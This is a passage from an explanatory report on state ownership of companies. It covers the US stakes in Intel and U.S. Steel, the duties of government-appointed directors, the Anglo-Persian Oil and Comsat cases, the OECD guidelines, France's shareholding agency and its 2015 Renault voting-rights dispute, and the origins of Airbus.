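The argument for the Intel stake is weaker. The CHIPS Act authorises grants and loans and does not mention equity. In 2022 the Senate did not adopt an amendment, proposed by Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, that would have required grant recipients to give the government warrants or shares. The government can reply that Congress declined to require equity but did not forbid it, and that the act lets the Commerce Department enter into "other transactions" on terms it thinks appropriate. Lawfare calls this reading expansive but not implausible. A harder objection is that the money was meant to encourage factory building, and the deal released Intel from promises to build.

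The third law, Title III of the Defense Production Act, probably supports the Defense Department's deal with the rare-earth miner MP Materials. It allows the president to support industrial production "without regard to the limitations of existing law" if Congress has appropriated the money.

The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 could limit all such deals. It bars federal agencies from acquiring a corporation to act as an agency unless a law specifically allows it. Lawfare interprets the act mainly as a possible limit on majority stakes, so the government's 9.9% stake in Intel is probably legal under it. Still, the act was one reason the Biden administration avoided taking equity in chipmakers.

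The companies' consent matters as much as the statutes, because a company that has agreed to a deal is unlikely to sue over it. U.S. Steel and Intel formally agreed to their deals, unlike the steel companies that won in the Supreme Court in 1952 after Harry Truman seized their mills. But Intel's shareholders had not agreed, and some of them sued.

### What the Intel documents show about the bargaining

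In their suit, they question the deal and blame Intel's directors for accepting it before knowing all its terms. Papers unsealed in late 2026 describe how the directors came to agree.

On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign, after a senator questioned Tan's investments in Chinese companies. After Tan visited the White House, Trump praised him. Tan did not mention a share deal when he reported to the board on 14 August. Four days later Dave Shapiro of the Commerce Department, apparently the official Trump later put on U.S. Steel's board, called Intel's chief financial officer. According to the board's minutes, Shapiro warned against "the mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" and said that Trump would announce the deal in four days.

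The directors heard that they could refuse, but that refusal would have consequences Shapiro could not predict. They also heard that they should consider the benefits of "having a friend in this administration". The formal terms, which arrived on 20 August, offered $5.7 billion in CHIPS Act money for 9.9% of the company and warrants (rights to buy shares later) for another 9.9% under certain conditions. According to the minutes, the board wanted to renegotiate, but it eventually accepted. The government has not exercised the warrants.

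The plaintiffs call this extortion and say the minutes show no sign that the directors took legal advice on whether the government could demand the shares. Intel and the Commerce Department say the deal was lawful, and Intel adds that it benefits from having the government's interests aligned with its own. Because Intel made the minutes at the time, they are good evidence of what the directors heard, though weaker evidence of Shapiro's exact words, which the finance chief relayed to the board. They leave little doubt that the company had only days to decide and feared the consequences of refusing.

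### How many stakes the government holds

In late 2026 the Los Angeles Times reported that the government had taken stakes in "dozens of public companies", without listing them. For most of the twentieth century Washington took shares in private firms mainly during emergencies and then sold them. It received warrants in Chrysler in 1980 and sold them in 1983, and it later disposed of the bank and car company shares it acquired in the 2008 financial crisis. The golden share in U.S. Steel has no end date, although some of its veto powers expire.

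Only a few of the current deals have well-documented terms, so they cannot all be classified as either governance rights or purely financial stakes. The three best-known deals differ considerably.

| Company | What the government holds | Control over decisions |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Steel | One Class G share with no economic value | Vetoes on listed matters and one director |
| Intel | About 9.9% of the shares, plus unexercised warrants | No board seat, and a promise to vote with the board |
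| MP Materials | Shares and warrants for about 15% | No special rights reported |

The government influences MP Materials through its contracts with the company. The Defense Department guarantees a minimum price for some of the company's rare earths and has agreed to buy the magnets it plans to make, so the department matters to the company more as a customer than as a shareholder.

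## Directors appointed by governments

The US government owns about 9.9% of Intel and has no seat on its board, yet it chooses a director of U.S. Steel because it holds a single share with no economic value. Board seats can come from a charter, a contract or a statute as well as from votes, so a state that has invested nothing can have several. Government-appointed directors can watch a company closely and argue with its managers, but they can rarely block decisions. British, American and German law all require them to put the company's interests ahead of those of the government that appointed them.

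### How a state gets a seat

Shareholders in a British company usually vote on each director separately, by ordinary resolution. A government with 51% of the votes can therefore fill every seat, and one with 49% may fill none.

Cumulative voting makes it easier for minority shareholders to elect a director. Each share carries as many votes as there are seats to fill, and a shareholder may give all their votes to one candidate. If there are nine seats, a government can fill one of them with just over a tenth of the shares. In a company with 1,000 shares, a government with 101 shares has 909 votes for its candidate. The other shareholders have 8,091 votes, so they cannot give nine candidates of their own more than 899 each, and the government's candidate is elected.

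A company's charter can give a government a board seat regardless of how many votes it holds, as U.S. Steel's does. German law lets a company's articles give a named shareholder, or whoever holds certain shares, the right to send members to the supervisory board, which oversees the managers. These members may fill up to a third of the shareholders' seats. The German state of Lower Saxony has had its own seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board.

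A contract is a weaker basis for appointing a director than a special share. The company can promise to nominate the government's candidate, but its shareholders have not signed the contract and may vote against him. In Britain they can also remove a director by ordinary resolution, whatever the company has agreed with him. A government that wants a secure seat on a British company's board would attach the right of appointment to its special share, so that it could at least appoint a replacement if shareholders removed its director.

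A board seat created by statute is the most secure, because only the legislature can take it away. French law reserves seats for the state on some boards, and the United States did the same at Comsat, a satellite company that Congress created in 1962.

### What one director can do

Boards decide by majority, so a single government-appointed director on a board of twelve can lose every vote. The director still receives the board papers, questions the executives and can have objections recorded in the minutes.

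Most of a government-appointed director's influence comes before the vote. In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Jerome Breslow* (1984), Breslow, Comsat's corporate secretary, said that managers settled most problems before a board meeting. If a director was still unhappy, the board might postpone the vote while staff found out what worried him. Recorded dissent was very rare. Breslow remembered one clear case, when John Johnson, a director who had run a Comsat subsidiary, opposed a partnership with IBM because he thought IBM was too big and had different goals. He either abstained or voted no, and Comsat went ahead.

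How much a government learns from a board seat also depends on which decisions come before the board. Until about 1979, Comsat's managers needed the board's approval to spend more than $100,000, so directors saw requests for single pieces of equipment. By 1984 the limit was $5 million, and directors saw far fewer decisions, although their legal rights had not changed.

Boards can also delegate decisions to committees. A state director who does not sit on the relevant committee may learn of a decision only after it is made, so the right to join every committee is useful.

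### Serving the company or the state

In Britain, directors owe their duties to the company. Under the Companies Act 2006 they must exercise independent judgment and do what they honestly think will make the company succeed for its members as a whole. The state benefits as one of those members, but a director may not favour what the state wants as a regulator or customer. The company's articles can relax the rule on independent judgment, for instance by letting a director follow certain instructions, but the other duties remain.

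Appointed directors can also breach their duties by doing nothing. In *Scottish Co-operative Wholesale Society v. Meyer* (1959), a co-operative society had appointed three of the five directors of a textile company and then starved the company of business. Those three directors did nothing to defend the company. The House of Lords found that the society had oppressed the minority shareholders and ordered the society to buy their shares.

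Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, requires directors to be loyal to the corporation and all its stockholders, whoever appointed them. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), two directors of UOP were also officers of its majority shareholder, Signal. They used UOP's information to work out that Signal could profitably pay up to $24 for each share it did not own. Signal paid $21, and UOP's other directors never saw the study. Delaware's Supreme Court held that Signal had not dealt fairly with the minority and refused to relax the duties of directors who serve two companies.

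Delaware law is more permissive about sharing information. If everyone understands that a director represents a particular stockholder, the courts generally let that stockholder see what the director sees. The board can still withhold documents from the director once their interests openly conflict.

In Germany, members of a supervisory board must keep the company's secrets, but sections 394 and 395 of the Stock Corporation Act make an exception for members whom a federal, state or local authority has put on the board. They may report to the authority if a law, the articles of association or an agreement notified to the board obliges them to. They may include business secrets if the report needs them, and the officials who read it must then keep those secrets. The exception does not cover voting, where these members must still act in the company's interest.

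Private interests can create the same conflict. Before Comsat sold any shares, its board was about to choose a New York bank to handle share transfers. One director, who ran a Chicago bank, insisted that his bank get the work. He won on a very close vote, according to Breslow, who heard the story from other directors and called the result a disaster for the company.

### A worked case

Suppose a ministry official sits on a company's nine-member board. In March the executives present a confidential plan to close a research laboratory and move its work abroad, which would save £40 million a year. They intend to announce it in June. The ministry would want the laboratory to stay open, but its golden share covers only the sale of assets.

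If the company is British, the official must ask whether the closure is good for the company. She can argue that it would anger the ministry, the company's biggest customer, and that losing its orders would hurt every shareholder. She cannot oppose the closure merely because the minister would. She also cannot tell the ministry about it unless the articles or the board allow her to. She should declare the conflict, and the other directors may ask her to leave the room. Her best option is probably to persuade the chairman to consult the ministry himself before the board decides.

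In a Delaware company, the ministry could probably see the plan in March if the board had always treated her as the ministry's representative. The other directors could respond by forming a committee without her. A German official with a duty to report could also tell the ministry in March, and the officials there would have to keep it confidential. If the company were listed, nobody who knew about the plan could trade its shares before June.

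The government-appointed director cannot stop the closure alone in any of the three countries. If the ministry learns of the plan in March, it has three months to offer a contract, threaten to withdraw one or ask for new legislation. If it learns in June, it has to fight a decision that the company has already announced. If the plan had been to sell the laboratory, the ministry might have had a veto, and early notice would have given it time to decide whether to use it.

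A board seat is most useful to a ministry when the director it appointed passes it information about the company, but that is also when the director is most likely to breach her duty to the company. A written right to information avoids this conflict because the company then informs the ministry directly.

### Anglo-Persian Oil

In May 1914 the British government agreed to buy a majority of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, later BP, which would supply the navy with fuel. The Spectator (1914) reported that it would pay £2 million for ordinary shares and £200,000 for preference shares and debentures. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Anglo-Persian Oil Company* puts the government's holding at 53%. This was enough to outvote all the other shareholders, but the government also took the right to appoint two directors. By 1918 the Admiralty nominated one and the Treasury the other, according to Hansard (1918).

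Under a new Article 91A, either of these directors could veto any resolution of the board or of a committee, a power ordinary directors did not have. The other directors could appeal to the government, meaning the Treasury and the Admiralty, the two departments behind the government's directors. The appeal protected shareholders from a director's rash veto, but not from one the government supported. It also eased the conflict of loyalty, because it moved the dispute from the boardroom to departments that could openly speak for the state.

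The company's other investors had reason to worry about an unlimited veto. On 20 May the Treasury sent the company a letter, which Hansard (1929) prints in full. The Treasury wrote that it would not be prudent or practicable to limit the veto in the articles. It promised instead to use it only on matters of "general policy", and gave four examples:

- the company's activities where they affected foreign, naval or military policy
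- a sale of the business or a change in the company's status
- control of new exploitation and the sites of wells
- sales of oil to foreigners, or unusually long contracts with others that might endanger supplies to the Admiralty

The government also promised to consider the company's financial interests whenever it intervened, but none of this was binding. The Treasury called the letter an assurance about "general lines" and refused to sign an agreement. The words "such as" before the list also allowed for matters it did not name.

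The assurance held in March 1929, when petrol prices had risen and some people wanted the government to force the company to cut them. The prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, refused and published the letter for the first time to explain why. But he had also concluded that British prices were no higher than world prices, so his refusal is weaker evidence of the assurance's strength than it would be if he had thought the company was overcharging.

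### Comsat

Congress wanted a global satellite network but disagreed about who should own it. Levin (1965), in *Organization and Control of Communications Satellites*, explains that Congress compromised, rejecting both government ownership and ownership by the telephone companies alone. The U.S. Congress' *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* (1962) authorised a private, profit-making company that would not be a government agency. The government held no shares, but the president appointed three of the fifteen directors, with the Senate's consent, for staggered three-year terms. Telephone and telegraph companies that owned shares elected six directors, and the other shareholders elected six.

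The president's three directors on Comsat's fifteen-member board could not block a decision alone. But if the telephone companies and the public shareholders disagreed, each side had six votes and needed eight, so the president's directors could decide the matter. Such a disagreement was a real possibility, because the telephone companies were Comsat's main customers and competitors as well as its owners.

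In 1969 Congress tied the telephone companies' seats to their shareholding but kept the president's three seats, according to the text published by JAXA, the Japanese space agency. Once the telephone companies owned less than 40% of the shares, the public shareholders elected at least eight directors, a majority of the board. AT&T, the largest of the telephone companies, sold its shares in 1973.

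Presidents often chose business people for these seats. Gerald Ford reappointed Frederic Donner, a former chairman of General Motors (White House, 1975), and Ronald Reagan chose Justin Dart, an executive of the food company Dart & Kraft (White House, *Nomination of Justin Dart To Be a Member of the Board*, 1982). Because such men did not depend on a ministry for their salaries, they could be independent of the government more easily than a civil servant could, but they also had less reason to report to it. In the boardroom disputes that Breslow recalled, the men who refused to back down were a company executive and a banker.

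The law let the government control Comsat without relying on the directors it appointed or requiring any director to choose between the company and the state. Regulators had to approve the technical design of Comsat's satellites, its borrowing and any new issue of shares, and could order it to expand the network. The company had to tell the State Department about negotiations with foreign bodies and keep it informed. If Comsat acted against the purposes of the Act, the attorney general could ask a court to stop it.

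### A serving official at U.S. Steel

David Shapiro, the Commerce Department lawyer on U.S. Steel's board, keeps his seat only while he works for the US government, and Trump can replace him at any time without asking the Senate.

Another Commerce official, William Kimmitt, holds the veto, according to AIST's *Trump Appoints Two Commerce Officials to Oversee U.S. Steel Golden Share Agreement* (2025). Separating the veto from the board seat makes Shapiro's position easier. He can vote for a plan because it is good for U.S. Steel, and Kimmitt, who has no duty to the company, can then refuse consent because it is bad for the country.

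But Shapiro and Kimmitt are colleagues, and Trump has told the company that the government must monitor it closely. Shapiro would be under pressure to pass on what he hears, and the president can end his time on the board if he does not. The arrangement would be clearer if the government published rules on what he may tell Kimmitt.

| | Anglo-Persian, 1914 | Comsat, 1962 | U.S. Steel, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
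| Basis of the seats | Articles of association | Act of Congress | Charter |
| Government's shares | About 53% | None | One golden share |
| State directors | Two | Three of fifteen | One |
| Who chose them | Admiralty and Treasury | President, with the Senate's consent | President alone |
| Veto | Either director, subject to appeal | None | A separate official |

### The OECD guidelines

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, sets out common, non-binding standards for governments that own companies in its *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2015), which its members revised in May 2024. The guidelines cover companies that a state owns or controls, and a golden share counts as control only if its powers are extensive enough.

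The OECD Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises recommend that one body exercise the state's ownership rights, or at least coordinate them, so that a company does not get contradictory orders from several ministries. They also recommend keeping this body separate from the officials who regulate the industry. Under the guidelines, the state should set clear objectives, leave the company free to pursue them, and change them only if the company's mission changes fundamentally.

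Governments should nominate directors openly and on merit. Politicians who can materially influence a company's operating conditions should not sit on its board, and those who have left office should wait a set period before joining. Civil servants may serve if they are qualified and follow rules on conflicts of interest, but the state should not appoint too many of them. Every director has the same legal responsibilities, and none should represent a particular group. A government should remove a director only for good cause, not because an election has changed the party in power.

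Under the guidelines, the state should treat private shareholders fairly and give them equal access to information. These shareholders should know about any public policy goal that could materially affect the company's results. The notes to the guidelines add that the state should get no more information than its shareholding entitles it to. They suggest rules for what officials on boards may report, and recommend that the state publish the areas in which it can give instructions. The state should set policy through the ownership body instead of through individual directors.

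By these standards Shapiro's appointment has weaknesses, although the guidelines may not strictly apply. He sits on the board only while he works for the government. Kimmitt, who holds the veto, also leads the agency that investigates foreign steelmakers for dumping, so the same official exercises the government's ownership power and regulates U.S. Steel's competitors.

### Political appointees and company performance

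Boubakri, Cosset and Saffar (2008), in *Political Connections of Newly Privatized Firms*, studied 245 companies that 41 countries had privatised between 1980 and 2002. Of these, 87 (36%) had a current or former politician on the board. They had worse accounting results than the others, but the politicians may not have caused the difference. Companies with politicians on the board tended to carry more debt and to work in regulated industries, where governments have more reason to want a seat and profits may be lower anyway.

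*Board Composition, Political Connections, and Performance in State-Owned Enterprises* (Menozzi, Gutiérrez Urtiaga and Vannoni, 2012) uses data on 1,630 directors of 114 Italian local utilities from 1994 to 2004. Companies with more politically connected directors employed more people and performed worse. A mayor might consider extra jobs a success, so part of the poor performance may reflect what the owner wanted rather than bad management.

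Directors' competence may also matter. Hau and Thum (2009), in *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, examined the careers of nearly 600 supervisory board members at Germany's 29 largest banks. Members at state-owned banks had much less experience of finance and management, and banks with less competent boards lost more in the financial crisis. With only 29 banks, it is hard to separate the effect of the board from other differences between public and private banks.

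Goldman, Rocholl and So (2009), in *Do Politically Connected Boards Affect Firm Value?*, found that the share prices of large American companies rose when the companies nominated politically connected directors. Those companies chose the directors themselves, presumably for their contacts, whereas a government chooses directors for its own reasons.

None of these studies isolates the effect of one official on an otherwise private board, which is the usual arrangement under a golden share. A single official can probably do less good than a few competent directors, but can also do less harm than a board full of politicians. The evidence for choosing directors on merit is stronger than the evidence for excluding the state. The OECD's older report *Boards of Directors of State-Owned Enterprises* drew on practice in more than 30 economies and concluded that efforts to shield boards from political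 intervention had generally worked.

### Who answers for the company

The case against insulating government-appointed directors from ministers is that voters blame ministers for what state-backed companies do. A minister who cannot instruct the directors he appoints has to answer for decisions he could not change. In the 1929 debate one MP complained that Britain was "absolutely at the mercy of some outside bodies" for its petrol. The government owned most of one of those companies and could veto any board decision, so critics did not see why it should do nothing about prices.

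The guidelines partly accept this argument, since they warn that a passive owner lets managers serve themselves. But they say governments should pursue political goals openly. If Baldwin had wanted cheap petrol, he could have required the company to sell it below the market price, published the cost and paid for it from the budget. Voters could then have judged whether it was worth the money, and private shareholders would not have borne the cost. Quiet pressure on a director would have hidden the cost and made it hard to tell who had made the decision.

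Setting a company's objectives works well for prices and jobs, which a government can discuss in public and pay for, but less well for matters such as naval supplies in 1914, when the government kept even the price of its oil secret. Ministers also cannot foresee every emergency when they set objectives. For cases like these, the Treasury kept a broad veto and promised to use it sparingly, so shareholders had to trust its promise.

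## France's shareholding agency and the Renault voting-rights dispute

The Agence des participations de l'État (APE), France's state shareholdings agency, manages most of the shares that the state owns directly. It dates from 2004 and reports to the economy minister. In mid-2025 its portfolio was worth €209 billion, according to a November 2025 report by the Sénat, the upper house of parliament. Energy companies such as EDF made up 37% of the portfolio. Shares in the listed industrial companies Airbus, Safran, Thales and Renault were together worth €31.9 billion. The agency also has holdings in the railways, the telecoms company Orange and the public broadcasters.

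France only partly follows the OECD's advice to put one body in charge of a state's shareholdings. Besides the shareholding agency, two other public bodies buy shares in companies: the Caisse des dépôts et consignations and the investment bank Bpifrance.

The state is meant to pay for new stakes by selling old ones, but large sales stopped in 2020. An amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, cites a finding by the national audit court that the general budget and money left over from earlier years now pay for a growing share of the purchases. For 2026 the government asked parliament for €5.4 billion and expected €3.2 billion of it to come from five sales that it would not name, more than three times the 2025 figure. The Assemblée member who reported on the request said there was too little information for an informed vote.

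### Directors and ministers

An August 2014 ordinance governs the state's board seats. In a company where it owns between 10% and 50%, such as Renault, the state can name one representative itself. It can also propose further directors, roughly in proportion to its stake, but the shareholders elect them. The agency makes sure the state's representatives on a board take consistent positions.

At majority state-owned companies, the government appoints the chief executive by decree. The agency usually gives ministers a ranked list of candidates, but ministers don't have to ask for one. In *L'État actionnaire* (2017), the Cour des comptes, France's audit court, reported that ministers had sometimes left the agency out, or told it to add a name after it had assessed the candidates. The court thought appointments worked better where the state was a minority shareholder, because a board committee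 ran the search.

The court also found that ministers' private offices settled most questions about state shareholdings case by case, without recording how. Ministries still expected a director to speak for them, although a director's duty is to the company. The ministries often agreed on the state's position before the board met, which left the board little to decide, and some directors complained that their board was informed of everything but made no decisions.

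Areva, a state-controlled nuclear company, shows that monitoring achieves little if ministers ignore it. The agency warned several times about Areva's risky expansion, but the government acted only in 2014 and 2015. By 2017 Areva had lost about €9.5 billion since 2010. Its legal form made things worse because the state's representatives sat on a supervisory board that had no say over contracts such as the one for a reactor in Finland, which led to very large losses. *Rapport général* (de Montgolfier and Vincent, 2015) cites an earlier finding by the audit court that Areva's managers could sign that contract on their own authority.

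### The French golden share

The French version of a golden share is the *action spécifique*. The government creates one by decree, converting an ordinary share it already owns, so the other shareholders do not have to amend the articles, as they would in a British company. The decree sets the share's rights, which can include approving any investor who passes an ownership threshold, vetoing the sale of assets listed in the decree, and sending a non-voting representative to the board. The state holds one in Thales and another in the energy company Engie, where it protects gas pipelines, storage sites and import terminals. It also held one in the oil company Elf Aquitaine until the European Court of Justice ruled against the share in 2002.

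France has recently relied more on ownership. When Atos, an IT group that made supercomputers, was in financial difficulty, some members of the Assemblée nationale proposed that the state buy 1% of the group for about €10 million and take an action spécifique with it. The government instead bought the supercomputer business, Bull, outright. Bull (2026) announced on 31 March that the sale was complete, at a price of up to €404 million including debt. The state now controls Bull's management and investment, and bears any losses.

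The audit court doubted that the state needed to own so much. It pointed out that France has only marginal holdings in Dassault Aviation and the missile maker MBDA, both essential to its armed forces, and protects its interests there mostly by other legal means.

### The Florange law

The Florange law of 29 March 2014, named after a town in Lorraine whose steelworks had lost its blast furnaces, let the state gain votes without buying shares. In any company listed on a regulated market, it gives two votes to each fully paid share that the same holder has kept in registered form for two years, unless the company's articles provide otherwise. Opting out requires a two-thirds majority of the votes cast by shareholders.

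Suppose a company has 1,000,000 shares and the state has held 150,000 of them in registered form for years. If no other holder qualifies for double votes, the state has 300,000 votes out of 1,150,000, or 26%, instead of 15%. If every other shareholder also qualified, the state would have 15% of the votes again. The law applies the same rule to all shareholders, but the state gains from it because the state rarely sells within two years and many investment funds do.

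The law followed a recommendation in a report by the industrialist Louis Gallois, who argued that companies needed patient shareholders to be able to invest. The law also helped the treasury. The state had to keep a third of the energy company GDF Suez, later renamed Engie, but could now meet that requirement with votes instead of shares. It could therefore cut its stake to 32.76% in 2015, knowing that double votes would bring its voting rights back above a third in April 2016.

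De Montgolfier and Vincent report that most companies accepted the change. EDF and the Paris airports company did not propose an opt-out. At Orange, a minority investor proposed one and got 43.3% of the votes. Air France's board wanted to keep one vote per share, so the state spent €42 million on extra shares before the meeting, raising its stake from 15.88% to 17.58%. The state also bought extra Renault shares before that company's meeting, spending thirty times as much.

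### Why Renault's board wanted to opt out

Renault and the Japanese carmaker Nissan had been allies since 1999. By 2015 Renault owned 43.4% of Nissan, and Nissan owned 15% of Renault. French law bars a company from voting its shares in another company that controls it, and it presumes control above 40%. Nissan therefore had no votes at Renault, while Renault could vote its whole stake in Nissan. Yet Nissan was the bigger business, making 62% of the vehicles the alliance sold in 2014 and contributing €1.56 billion of Renault's €2 billion profit.

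The French state also owned 15% of Renault. Because Nissan's shares carried no votes, this gave the state 17.8% of the votes, and double votes would raise that to 28%. Renault (2015) explained why the board opposed the change in a statement on the day of the shareholders' meeting. Nissan had put up with the imbalance for about 15 years because the partners trusted each other, but it now said that double votes would upset the alliance. The German carmaker Daimler, another partner, agreed. The board, apart from the state's representatives, asked shareholders to adopt "one share, one vote".

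On 8 April, three weeks before the meeting, the state announced that it was buying 14 million Renault shares through Deutsche Bank. Emmanuel Macron, later president, was the economy minister. The purchase cost €1.258 billion including fees, or €89.86 a share, and raised the state's stake from 15.01% to 19.7%. The government said from the start that it would resell the shares, and it hoped to do so by the end of the year.

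It also protected itself against a fall in the share price by buying options to sell the shares to Deutsche Bank at €76.73, which limited its possible loss to €183.8 million. To pay for the options, it gave the bank the right to buy the shares at €93.79, which limited its own gain to about €4 a share.

### The arithmetic of the vote

The board lost on 30 April. Its resolution got 60.53% of the votes and needed two thirds.

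Renault had 295.7 million shares, but shareholders could use only 247.7 million votes at the end of August, according to its regulatory notice *Informations relatives au nombre total de droits de vote et d'actions* (2015). Nissan's 44.4 million shares explain most of the difference, and shares that Renault held in itself probably explain the rest. Just Auto's *Furious Renault weighs options at AGM setback* reports a turnout of 72.5% at the April meeting, so shareholders cast about 179.6 million votes. Each voting share still had one vote, because the law's double votes would not begin until April 2016.

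Blocking the resolution took a third of the 179.6 million votes cast, or 59.9 million. The state's original 44.4 million shares would have been 25% of the votes cast. With 14 million more, it had 58.4 million, or 32.5%. It needed only another 1.5 million votes from other shareholders and received about 12.5 million.

Low turnout and Nissan's inability to vote its shares both helped the state. If everyone entitled to vote had done so, the state's 58.4 million shares would have been only 24% of the total. If Nissan had been able to vote and had backed the resolution, support would have risen to 68%, enough to pass.

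It is less certain whether the state needed the extra shares, because that depends on what their previous owners would have done with them, as the table shows. The table applies the August vote total to the April meeting, so its percentages could be off by a few tenths of a point.

| The 14 million shares | Votes cast | Votes for opting out | Support (66.7% needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state buys them and votes against (what happened) | 179.6 million | 108.7 million | 60.5% |
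| Previous owners do not vote | 165.6 million | 108.7 million | 65.6% |
| Previous owners turn out and vote like other private holders | 174.6 million | 116.7 million | 66.9% |
| Previous owners all vote for opting out | 179.6 million | 122.7 million | 68.3% |

De Montgolfier and Vincent thought the resolution would still have narrowly failed if the state had not spent €1.258 billion. The table suggests that the vote could have gone either way without that spending, which secured the resolution's defeat.

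Renault told Just Auto that the resolution would have passed with more than 92% without the state's votes. The published result implies a figure closer to 90%, but either way the state blocked a resolution that had the great majority of the other votes cast.

### The December 2015 agreement

The vote settled the legal question but not the dispute with Nissan, whose board had unanimously backed Renault's board. One idea was for Renault to cut its stake in Nissan below 40%, which would have restored Nissan's voting rights in Renault. Renault (2015) announced that its board had opened talks between the state and Nissan in November.

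Renault (2015) published the outcome on 11 December. The state kept its double votes, but a contract with Renault capped its votes on ordinary decisions at 17.9% of the total, or up to 20% if turnout was unusually high. Nissan's shares in Renault still carried no votes. In return, Renault promised not to interfere in how Nissan was run, for example by opposing Nissan's board on the appointment, dismissal or pay of Nissan's directors. According to Nissan (2015), it could increase its stake in Renault if Renault broke that promise.

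The limit did not apply to everything. The state could use all its votes on:

- dividends and the choice of its own representatives on the board
- the sale of more than half of Renault's assets
- deals with related parties that its representatives had not approved
- any change to the main agreement between Renault and Nissan, or any move to give Nissan votes
- a takeover bid, or any shareholder passing 15%

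The limit also applied only to ordinary shareholders' meetings, so the state kept its full voting weight on changes to the articles, which need a two-thirds majority. With 28% of all votes and turnout like that of April 2015, it would have had about 39% of the votes cast, enough to block such a change alone. Without double votes it would have had 25%.

The result looks much like a golden share. On everyday matters the state's voting power returned to its level before the dispute, and on a few fundamental ones the state had a veto or something close to it. Unlike a golden share, which costs almost nothing to hold, this arrangement required a 15% stake in Renault.

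### What happened to the alliance

Carlos Ghosn ran both companies, and Nissan's statement on the December agreement credited his leadership for the trust between them. That trust did not last long after his arrest in Tokyo in November 2018. In 2023 Renault moved 28.4% of Nissan's shares into a French trust, which does not vote them on most matters, leaving each company able to vote a 15% stake in the other. This gave Nissan the votes in Renault that the state's agreement had denied it. The 2015 dispute is at most one cause of the change, because much else had happened by then, including Ghosn's fall and Renault's need for money.

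The new balance weakened the state's position. At the 2025 annual meeting, shareholders with 213.9 million shares cast 307.8 million votes (Renault Group, 2025), so double votes still applied. The company reported turnout of 74.04%, which makes sense only if Nissan's shares now count towards the total. If the state still had 15% of the shares, all with double votes, it had about 29% of the votes at that meeting and could no longer block a change to the articles on its own.

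### Long-term shareholders and a foreign partner

The argument for the state is that long-term shareholders should have more say than short-term ones. The French state had been a shareholder in Renault for 70 years. In 2009, when the financial crisis left carmakers short of cash, it lent Renault about €3 billion, which the company repaid early. De Montgolfier and Vincent add that the state already owned 25.9% of Renault when Nissan first bought its 15% stake, so Nissan was used to a strong French shareholder. Nissan could not vote its shares because of a 1989 law against companies controlling themselves through subsidiaries, not because of the state's shareholding.

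Critics answer that the state won this vote by behaving like a short-term investor. Deminor's *French Government vs Renault*, from a firm that advises investors, describes the purchase as a stock-market tactic whose only aim was to have more votes at the meeting and sell afterwards. The options support this criticism, since the state had used them to pass much of the risk of owning the shares to a bank. But the state's 15% stake was a long-term one, and it bought the extra shares to protect the additional votes that the law gave to that stake.

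A more serious criticism is that the state wanted the votes to pursue aims that Nissan's shareholders had no reason to share. De Montgolfier and Vincent, who approved of the purchase, said it put the state in a better position to keep Renault rooted in France and preserve the French car industry. Because Renault appointed directors to Nissan's board, Nissan could reasonably fear that a government with 28% of Renault's votes would one day use Renault to move work from Japan to France. To end the dispute, the state accepted a promise of non-interference, which suggests that the fear was plausible.

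Double voting rights are reasonable in general, because any investor can earn them and shareholders can refuse them. At Renault, however, the state should have offered Nissan the December terms before the meeting. The board might then have withdrawn its resolution, and the state would not have needed to spend €1.258 billion. The government may have thought that nobody would negotiate until it had shown it could win, but it surprised the people whose consent it needed next.

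The audit court criticised the state for buying the shares without telling Renault's managers, its board or Nissan, even though the alliance rested on an understanding that the state would limit its stake while Nissan went without votes. In the court's view, the state had reduced its own room for manoeuvre. According to a paper from the Assemblée nationale, the result fell short of the government's hopes, perhaps because the government had underestimated Nissan's resistance.

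The shares were also hard to sell. Volkswagen's emissions scandal pulled down carmakers' share prices in September 2015, and Renault fell to €62.18. As the options expired between October and December, the state took cash from Deutsche Bank (€2.54 a share on the first day) and kept the shares, which were no longer protected against a fall in price. It still had them at the end of 2016 because the price was below what it had paid. In 2017 it sold Renault shares, along with shares in Engie and Peugeot, to help pay for the rescue of the nuclear industry, according to a budget report by the Assemblée nationale.

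The financial loss was probably modest compared with the €1.258 billion outlay, because the options covered part of the fall and the price later recovered. The greater drawback was that the money was unavailable for other uses for two years, at a time when Areva needed it. In exchange, the state could veto fundamental changes at Renault until Nissan regained its voting rights, but it gained little influence over ordinary business. The audit court found that the state still had little say in choosing Renault's managers and setting their pay.

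The court asked whether the state should remain the leading shareholder of carmakers indefinitely, and noted that the agency's published criteria for holding shares had not led it to give up any major stake. In Institut Montaigne's *L'impossible État actionnaire*, a former head of the agency wrote that he had once believed better rules and more professional staff could reconcile the roles of state and shareholder, but had come to think the roles were incompatible. According to the Sénat's 2025 report, Renault was still in the portfolio and the agency had not formally updated its investment doctrine since the 2020 pandemic.

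## Airbus and its state shareholders

The French government faced one foreign company in the Renault dispute, but at Airbus it shares ownership with two other governments. Airbus makes airliners, helicopters, military aircraft and satellites. France and Germany each own about 11% of the company, and Spain owns about 4%. Many of Airbus's unusual rules exist because France and Germany have insisted on equality with each other from the start.

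### An equal split

Airbus began in 1970 as a consortium backed by France, Germany, Britain and Spain. The present company dates from July 2000, when Aerospatiale Matra of France, DASA of Germany and CASA of Spain merged into the European Aeronautic Defence and Space Company (EADS), according to Airbus' *General information* (2026). EADS became Airbus Group in 2014. Britain had no stake in EADS, and in 2006 BAE Systems sold EADS its 20% of the airliner business.

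The German government owned no shares in EADS at first. The carmaker DaimlerChrysler, which owned DASA, held the German stake. The French state held its shares through Sogeade, a company it shared with the private Lagardère group, and Spain held its shares through a state holding company, SEPI. All three pledged their shares to a partnership that cast the votes as a block. According to EADS's annual registration document (EADS, 2013), the block had 50.4% of the votes at the end of 2011. Sogeade and Daimler each had 183,337,704 shares.

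The founders also split the top posts equally, with one Frenchman and one German sharing each. EADS had two chairmen, Jean-Luc Lagardère and Manfred Bischoff, and two chief executives, Philippe Camus and Rainer Hertrich. In 2007, after costly delays to the A380 airliner, the shareholders replaced this arrangement with a single German chairman and a single French chief executive, and put a German in charge of the airliner business. When Tom Enders, a German, became chief executive in 2012, a Frenchman became chairman.

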